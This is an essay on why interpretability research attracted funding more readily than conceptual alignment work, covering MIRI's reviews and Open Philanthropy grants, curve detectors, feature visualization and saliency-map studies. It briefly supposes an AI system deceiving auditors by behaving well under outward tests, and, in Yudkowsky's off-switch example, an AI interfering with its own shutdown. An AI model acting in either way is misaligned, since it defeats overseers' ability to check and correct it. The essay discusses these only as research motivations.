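# Publishable results and scientific prestige as reasons for funding interpretability research

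## What does it mean to say that prestige and publishable results drove interpretability funding?

Interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the network until it does its task well. Nobody writes down the steps the network follows, and looking at the numbers does not reveal them. People who fear that advanced AI could do enormous harm have funded this research. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field, reports millions of dollars in grants from charities in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct donations where they do the most good.

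One explanation for the funding is that interpretability gave outsiders something they could see, measure, publish and respect, while the more philosophical work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) mostly did not. This explanation combines several claims. Separating them requires some knowledge of what each kind of research produces and how machine learning researchers judge whose work is good.

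### A neuron and a theorem

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to identify the internal computations behind a model's behaviour. Chris Olah, then a researcher at OpenAI, coined the term for the Circuits thread, a series of articles that opened with *Zoom In* (2020). Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four current uses of the term, from a strict one that requires research to establish causes inside the network to a loose one that covers all AI interpretability. One of the four is social and applies "mechanistic" to any work from the community that grew up around Olah's research. This use matters for funding because grants go to people and groups as much as to methods.

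The community looks for features and circuits. A feature is a pattern of activity in a network that corresponds to something a person can name, such as a wheel. A circuit is a group of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes a circuit as a subgraph of the network, with neurons as nodes and weighted connections as edges. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the AI company he founded with Olah and others, gives an example from vision models in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. A neuron that detects cars takes input from neurons that detect wheels, and responds when the wheels are underneath.

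Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied a simpler feature in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They focused on one neuron, 3b:379, which they claimed detects curves at a particular orientation. They first used feature visualization, which means optimizing an image to activate a chosen neuron strongly. The resulting images always contained curves, even when the team also optimized for variety. Cammarata then sorted over 800 real images by hand, without seeing how the neuron had responded to them, and his labels matched the responses well. The team also drew artificial curves of varying bend and angle. The best of these raised the neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average over the dataset.

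The evidence has gaps. The neuron fires in about 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and Cammarata could see no curve in many of the weak cases. When the team weighted each response by its contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later reported more curve features that the neuron-by-neuron study had missed. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Still, anyone who can recognize a curve can follow the original evidence and see how to check it.

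Conceptual alignment work relies mainly on argument, definition and mathematics, without experiments on current models. The main example is agent foundations, the mathematical programme on ideal reasoning and decision-making at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) asked how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not yet had time to prove or refute. Ordinary probability theory does not help, because it requires the reasoner to be at least as sure of any consequence of a belief as of the belief itself, which rules out doubt about a statement that is true but unproven.

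Their solution treats probabilities as prices. Each day the reasoner offers to buy or sell shares in a sentence at a price equal to the sentence's current probability, and a share pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A trader is a rule for what to buy and sell each day. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that a computer can run efficiently (in polynomial time) can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited sum.

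If a reasoner kept pricing claims that the *n*th digit of π is a 7 at 50 cents, even for very large *n*, a trader could sell one share for each new digit, pay out a dollar about one time in ten, and make about 40 cents a share on average, forever. So a logical inductor has to lower the price to around 10 cents. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the central theorem that, for any process that gradually produces theorems, there is a computable sequence of prices that meets the criterion for a logical inductor.

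A logician can check that proof, so the theorem is at least partly legible, meaning that a competent outsider can assess it without sharing the researcher's background views. It is harder to judge how much progress the theorem represents. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that it is unclear what would count as a satisfactory solution in this area, and they call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". To see it as progress on AI risk, one must also accept that understanding idealized reasoners will help people to control real ones.

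The curve neuron has the same kind of gap. Researchers can be certain that it detects curves without knowing whether this makes any AI system safer. Amodei concedes that the wider field's progress, though scientifically impressive, also does not directly show how to reduce the risks. But machine-learning researchers already disagreed about whether the parts of a vision network represent anything a person could name, and the curve neuron bore on that question. The finding could therefore earn respect from people with no interest in AI risk.

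### How machine learning gives credit

In machine learning, the papers that count for a career appear mainly at a few annual conferences, including ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and less often in journals. Several researchers review and score each submission. An area chair, usually more senior, weighs the scores and comments and recommends acceptance or rejection. ICLR received 2,978 submissions in 2021 and 18,790 in 2026, with an acceptance rate of about 30% over the whole period, according to *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026).

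Hiring committees and grant panels rely on publication lists because they cannot read everything and few of their members know every subfield. A student with one well-received paper also tends to find it easier to get a good supervisor, a fellowship and computing time, all of which help with the next paper.

Conference acceptance is a noisier signal than its weight in careers would suggest. Xu and colleagues compared papers with nearly the same average score, around 5.0, across topics. The conference accepted 52.6% of those in the five most favoured topics and 6.6% of those in the five least favoured. These are extremes; in 2026 the median gap between two topics at that score was about 6 percentage points, and the data cannot show which decisions were right. Fashion may play some part. In 2026 ten fast-growing topics had an average acceptance rate of 32.5%, against 24.6% for ten established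 topics that were growing slowly or shrinking, though the two groups' median scores were close. If growth itself helps papers get accepted, then money that makes a field grow can also raise its academic standing, which makes it harder to show that the standing brought the money.

Benchmarks are the other major source of credit. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes them as standardized tests for evaluating and comparing computer systems. A method that beats the previous best score gives reviewers a result they can quickly understand. The classic example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, which *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls inseparable from the deep learning revolution of the 2010s. The book also grants critics' complaints that benchmarks perpetuate social biases and favour large companies. Neither the curve neuron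 nor the logical inductor came with such a score. Cammarata and colleagues even left out a precision-recall curve, a standard way to report a detector's accuracy, because errors in the hand labels could have dominated the result.

### Who pays

The explanation fits philanthropies most naturally, and the chief one is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and it has funded AI safety since 2015. When announcing the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said that it chooses causes by importance, neglectedness (how little philanthropic money a cause already attracts) and tractability (how much more progress philanthropic money could buy). When a cause's goals can't readily be measured, it relies on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking. Its example is the risk of a catastrophe from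 bioterrorism, but AI risk has the same difficulty.

The criteria of tractability and neglectedness conflict here. Visible results are evidence of tractability, and when the final goal is far off, an intermediate goal with visible results is an obvious thing to fund. But once a field has enough prestige to attract other donors, it is less neglected, and this donor's next dollar should do less good there.

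Science agencies, such as the US National Science Foundation, rely heavily on panels of outside researchers, so academic opinion directly influences their decisions. AI companies pay staff to do interpretability research on their own models and don't need a panel's approval. Venture investors buy shares in start-ups to earn a return. These categories overlap a little, since Amodei mentions that Anthropic also invests in interpretability start-ups.

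### Three claims in one

To say that prestige and publishable results drove the funding is to assert three things:

1. *Legibility.* The work produced results that competent outsiders could assess.
2. *Esteem.* Reviewers and other scientists valued those results.
3. *Motive.* Funders paid for the work because of that legibility or esteem.

The curve neuron supports legibility, at least for that sort of finding. Esteem is harder to assess, because researchers can earn it without peer review. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, most mechanistic work until mid-2023 appeared on blogs and forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops, and some alignment researchers argued against publication for fear of speeding up dangerous capabilities. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a database of academic literature, and found only 23 publications for 2024 under "mechanistic interpretability"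 combined with "machine learning", compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning". The smaller number is an undercount, since such databases omit blogs and many relevant papers never use the label. Even so, funders who backed this work in 2021 or 2022 were mostly not paying for conference papers.

The argument can fail on motive even if everything before it is true. Suppose a foundation officer becomes convinced that somebody will one day have to check AI systems for hidden deception, so she funds a group to study the insides of networks. The group publishes striking pictures, gets papers accepted at conferences and impresses scientists elsewhere. Five years later, an observer sees legible results, academic esteem and many grants, and wrongly concludes that the results and esteem brought in the grants. The officer would have funded the work anyway, and her money helped produce the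 papers.

Something like this may have happened at Anthropic. Amodei recalls that the founders made interpretability a central part of the company's direction from the start. Olah had by then led the work on vision models, and that work was legible. Yet the people who decided to pay for more of it had watched it from close up and had no need of a reviewer's opinion. (One should allow for hindsight here, as this is a founder's account written some years later. The early results may also have formed the founders' convictions in the first place.)

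Funding can also influence prestige. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that financial and social incentives have led researchers from an older tradition, the study of language models within natural language processing, to adopt the "mechanistic" label.

Published results can also persuade a funder without their prestige mattering to her. She might read about the curve neuron, conclude that networks are more comprehensible than she had thought, and fund the research because she now believes it could succeed. A different funder might have no view on neural networks and pay because respected scientists approve, and only this second funder is motivated by prestige. One way to distinguish the two motives is to ask whether the funder would still have given the money if the same findings had appeared on an obscure blog.

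### Rival explanations, and how to tell them apart

At least four other explanations could account for the same money. The first is the safety argument for auditing models. A deceptive system might behave well under every outward test, so auditors need to look inside it, which Amodei compares to an MRI scan. The second is that laboratory founders believed in the research and could commit their companies' money to it. The third is commercial use, since some customers need explanations, which the law requires for mortgage decisions, for instance, and a company that can supply them has an advantage. The fourth is the supply of willing researchers. Funders need applicants, and since 2021 the training programme MATS has brought newcomers from outside machine learning into the field.

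None of these excludes the others, and the mixture probably differs between a foundation and a company. Three kinds of evidence would help distinguish them.

The most accessible evidence is the reasons funders state in grant pages and requests for proposals (public calls that name the research a funder wants to pay for). These reasons deserve weight, especially when they are specific. But they are biased, because a funder with a mission will describe its grants in terms of that mission, and hardly any funder writes that it chose a project because it looks respectable.

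Rejected applications would be better evidence of a funder's reasons. Suppose a foundation receives two applications with equally good safety arguments, one promising an experiment with a measurable outcome and the other a set of definitions. If it funds the experiment and records that it had no way to assess the definitions, then its decision depended on how easily it could assess the work, not only on the safety argument. Funders rarely publish their refusals, so such evidence is scarce.

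The remaining evidence is how funding changes after a good or bad review, such as the outside reviews of MIRI's papers that Open Philanthropy commissioned. The timing of these changes is only partial evidence that prestige mattered, since a funder may learn something true about the work from a good review. Conference decisions can help separate the two explanations because they are noisy. One could compare many pairs of interpretability papers that received the same reviewer scores, where the conference accepted one and rejected the other. If the accepted papers' authors then received grants much more often, acceptance itself probably attracts funding.

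One episode offers a hint about company funding. Amodei mentions reports, which he does not vouch for, that the ICML conference rejected a popular workshop on mechanistic interpretability on a pretext. In the same essay, he writes that Anthropic is "doubling down" on the subject.

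## Why was conceptual alignment work hard for outside reviewers to credit?

In 2016, Open Philanthropy had to decide how much money to give MIRI, the nonprofit behind agent foundations. Open Philanthropy's staff had talked with MIRI for years and still found the research hard to assess. MIRI was outside mainstream academia and its research problems often didn't fit any academic subfield, so few people clearly had the background to evaluate them. Open Philanthropy therefore organized its own review and published much of it.

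MIRI was then spending about $2 million a year. The largest grant under consideration was $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more full-time researchers.

### Five results and twelve reviewers

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection leaned towards work by newer staff, partly to better show whether an additional researcher was likely to contribute something valuable. Four of the results concerned how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical claims, which is the problem behind logical induction. The fifth concerned systems that reason about computations like their own.

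Four technical advisors took part in Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI's research: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei. Olah and Amodei later worked together on interpretability at Anthropic, but the published reviews are anonymous, so readers can't tell from them what either man thought. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Daniel Dewey, its program officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and how it might make advanced AI safer.

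One of the five results was an early form of logical induction. MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted it kept confidential, so no outside academic reviewed it. Dewey and Christiano wrote reviews based on a presentation.

*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), a reply by MIRI's director, Nate Soares, reproduces the reviewers' instructions in an appendix. The outside academics were to judge the quality of the argument, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and what the results added to the understanding of reasoning under deductive limits. Questions about AI risk went to the advisors. This division was sensible because a logician can tell whether a theorem is new without an opinion about dangerous AI.

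The review form used in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) measured difficulty by asking how long somebody else would need to get comparable results. The answers varied widely. The reviewer of *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. For *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, one reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The other estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof. For *Inductive Coherence*, one reviewer left the question blank and the other could not judge.

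Fallenstein and Kumar's paper considers a program that should install a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is sound. Ideally, the new version could then check its own successor in the same way. But Gödel proved that a consistent, sufficiently strong logical system cannot prove its own consistency, so the program cannot fully verify a successor that reasons exactly as it does. To avoid this limit, Fallenstein and Kumar add a series of assumptions, each asserting the existence of another inaccessible cardinal, an infinity so large that the standard axioms of set theory cannot prove it exists. A system that assumes *n* + 1 of these cardinals can accept what a successor proves by assuming *n*, so the program can be replaced many times before the assumptions run out. They implemented the scheme in HOL, a proof-checking system based on higher-order logic.

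The outside reviewer called the paper exceptionally well written and an important milestone, but noted that nobody had yet tried the method on an actual self-updating program. The paper had an advantage with such a reader because it belonged to an established field, had appeared at that field's conference, and came with working software. One advisor said that many people won't take an idea of this kind seriously without an implementation.

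Reviewers found the other two papers harder to credit. *Inductive Coherence* gives a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims while respecting the logical relations between them. For example, if two claims exclude each other, their probabilities should add up to no more than 1, even before anyone knows which is false. One outside reviewer asked why these particular properties were the right ones and noted that the algorithm's running time grows double-exponentially. The other wanted a natural example in which the method gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods did not. Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness.

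*Asymptotic Convergence* is about forecasting the results of computations when the answers arrive after longer and longer delays. One reviewer found gaps in the proof of a key lemma. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications. The same reviewer asked why the authors had not used a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares replied that the paper's third section was built around a case where that method fails. In that case, a single fair coin toss settles a whole run of outcomes, and by the end of a run of heads the method is almost certain of heads.

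Outside reviewers could assess much of this work. They found a faulty argument, compared the results with earlier literature and estimated how hard the results were to obtain. They had much more trouble judging whether the results were valuable. The second reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* called its significance largely a subjective question.

### Doubts about relevance and doubts about quality

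Open Philanthropy called the reviewed work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with Fallenstein and Kumar's paper as a notable exception. Kosoy's *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft, got very mixed reviews. After talking to the advisors, Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors insisted on "unsupervised" because they thought a student with a good supervisor would do substantially more.

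Open Philanthropy turned down the $1.5 million option and gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It had two complaints about the research that are easy to confuse.

One objection was that the work probably did not matter much for AI safety. The advisors strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. This is a substantive disagreement about what future AI will be like. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper drew the same objection, despite praise for its technical quality. One advisor thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work he or she knew of but still rated it less promising than usual as safety research, because future systems would probably rely on rules of thumb and use logic only where it helped.

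The other complaint, and the only one about legibility, was that the quality of the work was hard to judge. The advisors raised it repeatedly in their reviews, often by admitting doubts about their own ability to judge. Two said they were not well qualified to assess the technical merit of the HOL paper. The advisor who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* thought it very possible that they had misunderstood the result, and said that it "doesn't feel to my aesthetic" like a deep one.

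That advisor also gave an example of what good research in the area would look like. Researchers knew that Q-learning, a popular method for training systems by reward, systematically overestimates how good a situation is. A later variant, double Q-learning, corrects this error and also improved the performance of modern deep-learning systems. A reader can see the error, the correction and the improvement without first accepting a theory about advanced AI, whereas *Inductive Coherence* had no comparable result.

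In practice the complaints overlapped somewhat, because MIRI's papers hardly explained how they related to safety. Advisors had to reconstruct the connection from blog posts and conversations, and one openly speculated about why MIRI cared. Open Philanthropy also combined the complaints in its conditions for renewing support after two years. To renew, it would probably need a stronger and "easier-to-evaluate" case for the work's relevance, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine-learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

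Being hard to evaluate also helped MIRI's case for funding. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if its own assessment was wrong, the value of supporting MIRI could be great, partly because traditional funders were unlikely to step in (the neglectedness criterion). It also wanted to recognize MIRI's early writing on the alignment problem, increase the number and variety of researchers, and compensate senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. A funder that cared only about respectable output would have had little reason to give $500,000 after reviews like these.

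### MIRI's defence

MIRI had told Open Philanthropy beforehand that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. Soares put the chance of a "good" outside review at 20% for *Inductive Coherence*, 8% for *Asymptotic Convergence*, 25% for the *Optimal Predictors* draft and 10% for the HOL paper.

If MIRI was right, the bad reviews carried little information. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers would be unimpressed 95% of the time if MIRI had made no progress, and 80% of the time if it had. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance of progress should then lower that only to about 46% on hearing that the reviewers were unimpressed. This is awkward for a funder, because the argument discounts bad reviews equally whether the work is good or bad, and it leaves open what evidence would distinguish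 the two.

The HOL paper also counts against this explanation. Soares had expected most readers not to understand the paper, but its reviewer understood and admired it without any long conversation with MIRI. However, the reviewer was admiring a piece of theorem-proving, which readers in that field already know how to value, so the review is weaker evidence that reviewers could recognize progress on MIRI's less familiar problems.

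Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's senior researcher, went further in an email that Soares appended to his reply. He thought progress at this stage consisted mainly of getting clearer about the problems, and gave the off switch as an example. At first people only joke that holding an AI's off switch might be dangerous. Later they recognize the open problem of making an AI indifferent to whether anyone presses the switch, so that it has no reason to interfere. Then someone solves the problem for an idealized machine with unlimited computing power, and much later someone finds a version that works in practice. Yudkowsky counted even a failed early proposal as a lot of progress, because it took people beyond joking about the problem.

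Yudkowsky expected the ideas that eventually went into a safe AI to have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long. A reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He saw an impressively difficult proof as more often a sign that researchers were still confused. If he was right, the time somebody else would need to derive a result is a poor measure of its value, since the best ideas would look easy once written down. But many worthless ideas look easy too, so reviewers would still need another measure.

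Soares's more specific objection was that reviewing the papers one at a time hid what was interesting about them. He agreed that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was compelling on its own. The first gave a method that respected the logical relations between claims, and the second gave one that learned from statistical patterns, such as the frequency of each digit in π. Surprisingly, the simple methods for doing these two things could not be combined. The advisor who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* did notice this in a MIRI blog post, and thought it might be more interesting than the paper.

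When it announced the grant, MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" but the criticisms reasonable. It claimed that the two papers had led directly to logical induction, but conceded that either its exposition was weak or the importance of the results was hard to see from the papers alone. Soares also traced much of the disagreement to two beliefs about the world. He thought that very capable systems would be much harder to align without a principled understanding of how they reason, and that basic research could do more to change what kind of AI people built first. Clearer papers would not have resolved the disagreement over either belief.

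By 2017 Dewey thought there was only about a 10% chance that this line of research, if it matured, would significantly help people build aligned AI, partly because so few AI researchers had taken it up. He would have expected a fair number of them to recognize good basic science, even in an unfamiliar style. He considered that MIRI's isolation and odd way of writing might have put them off. He believed something like that had happened with its work on decision theory, which he rated highly although few philosophers championed it. But a handful of philosophers who had studied that work seriously vouched for it, and he knew of no similar group of AI researchers who vouched for agent foundations.

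Dewey also thought academic esteem could help bring people into the field. He expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants at that time to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and AI risk, and research that didn't interest most AI researchers would attract fewer of them. On this view, respect from other scientists is a reason to fund research even when it provides no evidence about whether the research is correct. Dewey still favoured some support for agent foundations because hardly anyone else would fund it.

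### One reviewer and $3.75 million

An eminent reader then responded favorably to MIRI's work. In October 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017). The grant provided $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the previous rate, and its total exceeded the $3 million over two years that Open Philanthropy had declined to give in 2016. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) describes it as by far the largest contribution the organization had received.

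Open Philanthropy attributed the decision largely to a very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed machine learning researcher. It said this person was interested in AI safety and was considered outstanding by at least one of its close advisors and by the machine learning community generally. It had not previously found anyone who met these criteria to a similar degree and was similarly excited about MIRI's technical work.

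Logical induction was a better candidate for such a review than the papers that preceded it. It handles both papers' problems with the market described earlier, in which no efficient trader can make unlimited profits at limited risk. Traders can profit when they spot prices that violate a logical relation or neglect a statistical pattern, so the prices have to take account of both. Garrabrant and colleagues collected properties that earlier writers, going back to I. J. Good in 1950, had wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They derived many of these from the single requirement about traders, a result that a mathematician can appreciate without caring about AI risk. They also related that requirement to the classic argument that a rational person's beliefs should not allow a bookmaker to take their money for certain.

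The two grants are useful to compare because Open Philanthropy's overall opinion of the research changed so little between them. Its advisors' views, on balance, still left it sceptical that the work was valuable. But it now had much better evidence that one of the results was good, and it was more confident that MIRI's research had at least a nontrivial chance of proving extremely valuable. The second grant was larger by $750,000 a year, and it came when the work had become easier to judge and better regarded, though most doubts about its relevance remained.

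Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in AI safety by 2017, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an outsized endorsement. It said that it would not generally make a comparable grant to a lab on the strength of one such review, and that this review counted because of the existing case for MIRI, including its history in the field and its shared values. The result was new to outside reviewers, so some of the increase may reflect better research.

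It is harder to tell whether the reviewer's prestige or the content of the review persuaded Open Philanthropy. A strong researcher's opinion is evidence about a theorem, and a foundation without its own experts in the area has good reason to rely on it. Still, two of the three qualifications Open Philanthropy listed are about reputation. Christiano had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisors and was already the most optimistic of them in 2016, but his optimism had not secured the larger grant. An equally enthusiastic review from an unknown mathematician would probably have led to less funding.

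Conceptual alignment work could win academic respect, and in this case the reviewer's standing led Open Philanthropy to fund it. But the respect that influenced the decision came from one person, after a search had found nobody comparable. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years. It saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and set the amount by pooling the judgments of a committee.

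## What did interpretability's pictures and demonstrations show, and how well did they hold up?

Interpretability researchers could show outsiders their results without first asking them to judge a definition. From 2015 they had images of what parts of a vision network respond to, and by 2024 they could let people talk to a language model whose behaviour they had changed by altering its internals. From 2018, several research groups tested whether people understood a network better after seeing such results.

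### From noise to picture

To make a feature visualization, a researcher first chooses a target inside the network. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) lists several options: a neuron at one position in the image, a channel (one feature detector repeated at every position), a whole layer, or the network's score for a category such as "dog". Most of its images target channels.

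The target's activation depends on the pixels of the input image, so a computer can calculate how much making each pixel slightly brighter would raise or lower the activation. This list of effects is the gradient. If a neuron's activation equalled three times the brightness of one pixel minus twice the brightness of its right-hand neighbour, the gradient would be (3, −2). Each step would then brighten the left pixel and darken the right one, producing a light-to-dark edge. In a real network, the researcher starts with random noise, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, recalculates the gradient and repeats. This is called gradient ascent. Olah and colleagues took 2,560 steps for each image.

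Without further constraints, the procedure mostly produces another kind of noise, made of fine patterns that mean nothing to a person but activate the target very strongly. Olah and colleagues did not fully understand why, but suspected that layers which skip pixels or merge neighbouring ones were partly responsible.

Researchers therefore add constraints to make the images recognizable. Some blur the image at every step or penalize differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses fine patterns but also discourages real edges. Others shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements build up. Olah and colleagues shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. They also changed the mathematical description of the image so that large, smooth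 patterns were easier to reach than fine ones. The strongest constraint, a second model trained on real photographs, gives the most lifelike pictures, but Olah and colleagues warned that a viewer may be unable to tell which parts came from the network under study and which from the second model.

So a finished picture reflects both the network and the constraints. Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization*, a critical essay with the same title as the 2017 article, describes how the computer adjusts pixels to raise an activation while researchers adjust the procedure, keeping changes that make the pictures easier for them to understand. The essay compares this to a psychologist trying one analysis after another until a result is statistically significant. If researchers keep adjusting until the pictures are intelligible, intelligible pictures can't confirm that the network learned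 intelligible features. According to the essay, nobody had conclusively shown that the fine patterns are irrelevant to how networks classify ordinary photographs. It still describes the pictures as useful for forming hypotheses.

Olah and colleagues gave their own example of a misleading picture. A single visualization of one channel had eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the channel detected the tops of dogs' heads. They then optimized several images at once and rewarded differences between them. Some of these images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the channel seemed to respond mainly to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated it supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars, which made them doubt that single neurons are the right thing to study. They concluded that feature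 visualization would never be enough by itself.

### From DeepDream to CLIP

The first of these images to become famous came from a Google blog post, *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015). The method started with an ordinary photograph and repeatedly adjusted it to amplify whatever a chosen layer detected. If a cloud looked slightly like a bird, each adjustment made it more like a bird, which strengthened the layer's response at the next step, until a detailed bird appeared. The network had been trained mostly on pictures of animals, so it produced mostly animals. Google released the code as DeepDream.

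These images could show a non-specialist that a network trained only to sort photographs also holds much of the information needed to draw them. The post's most useful picture was a less spectacular one, in which Mordvintsev and colleagues optimized images for the category "dumbbell" and got dumbbells with muscular arms attached. Perhaps the network had never been shown a dumbbell that nobody was holding. A viewer could spot the mistake without knowing the mathematics. But the dreamlike scenes were made by amplifying an entire layer at once, so they revealed little about what any particular component did. The 2017 article targeted single channels instead, and readers could browse a picture for every channel in the network.

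*Activation Atlas*, by Shan Carter, Olah and others (2019), gave an overview of a whole layer. They recorded how the layer responded to a very large number of images, averaged similar responses, made a feature visualization for each average, and arranged the results as a map with similar ones close together. A viewer could see regions for animals, plants or vehicles and how they blended into each other. Each tile on the map was made under the same constraints as any other feature visualization.

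In 2021, researchers at OpenAI described neurons in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Olah gave examples in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. One neuron responded to the colour yellow, to the written word "yellow", and to the words "lemon" and "banana". Another responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and his written name. Olah compared them to a human neuron, well known in neuroscience, that responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to her name. Responses to both photographs and words are better evidence than a single synthetic image, because a photograph and a written word look almost nothing alike even when they refer to the same thing. They don't show what the rest of the network does with the neuron's response.

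### Can people use the pictures?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether the pictures help people predict what a network will do. They used the same network and image-making method as Olah and colleagues. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it very weakly, then picked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

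Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images, so the images clearly contained information. They scored 92% with the real photographs that activated the channel most, which the team had included for comparison. With the photographs, they were also more confident, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. This first experiment had only ten participants, but a second with 23 found a larger difference, with scores of 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs.

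Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, since participants were making predictions about other photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network handles natural images. That seems right for anyone who has to rely on the network, though synthetic images may still give researchers ideas that photographs would not. The study also addressed the suspicion that researchers publish only their clearest pictures. Participants did slightly better on channels that Olah and colleagues had picked out as interpretable than on random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. People with experience of neural networks also did not do significantly better than beginners. However, the samples were so small that the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

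Defenders of feature visualization argued that optimization could separate what causes a neuron to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces in photographs, for example, so it is hard to tell from photographs which of the two a neuron responds to. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this argument by covering part of a photograph with a plain square. Participants saw two copies with the square in different places and chose the one they thought would activate the unit more. Someone who understands what causes the activation should be able to choose correctly.

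The experiment involved 323 people recruited online, plus the two lead authors. Participants who saw no reference images were right about 60% of the time, presumably because some patches are obviously more important than others. Accuracy was about 68% with feature visualizations and 66% to 67% with photographs and the other alternatives, so feature visualizations did not show the claimed advantage in identifying causes.

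*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) found that none of the newer vision models it tested was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the old network behind most of the published pictures, and that the most recent designs did somewhat worse. Networks had become much larger by then, which gave some reason to hope for improvement, because a network with more units might not need to store several features in each one. The study compared nine models on a task much like Borowski's. They ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. The team collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 of the responses passed every quality check.

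With photographs as references, participants were right about 80% of the time across the models. This figure depended heavily on the test being easy, since the two photographs in each question came from the extreme ends of the unit's range. When the team replaced them in two of the models with slightly less extreme ones, from the 99th percentile of activations, accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic images as references it was close to chance. As with the curve neuron, people could recognize what activated a unit most but had much more trouble with the rest of its behaviour.

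These experiments tested one unit at a time. If a network represents a concept across many units, people could fail the test even though the concept is there and a better method would find it.

### When the picture and the network disagree

A feature visualization shows what a unit responds to in general, while a saliency map marks the parts of one image that supposedly mattered to the network's decision. Some saliency methods turned out to produce convincing maps even when the network had learned nothing.

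*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. The team replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and made a new map at each stage. A map that explains what the network learned should change drastically. The maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, barely changed. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after the team had randomized several blocks of layers, although by then the map's pattern of positive and negative values was uncorrelated with the original.

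Adebayo and colleagues also trained a network on images with shuffled labels. It memorized the labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images but doing no better than chance on new ones. Some of its saliency maps still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. They also found that saliency maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a neural network. People expect an explanation of a bird photograph to highlight the bird, so a mere outline of the bird looks like a good explanation.

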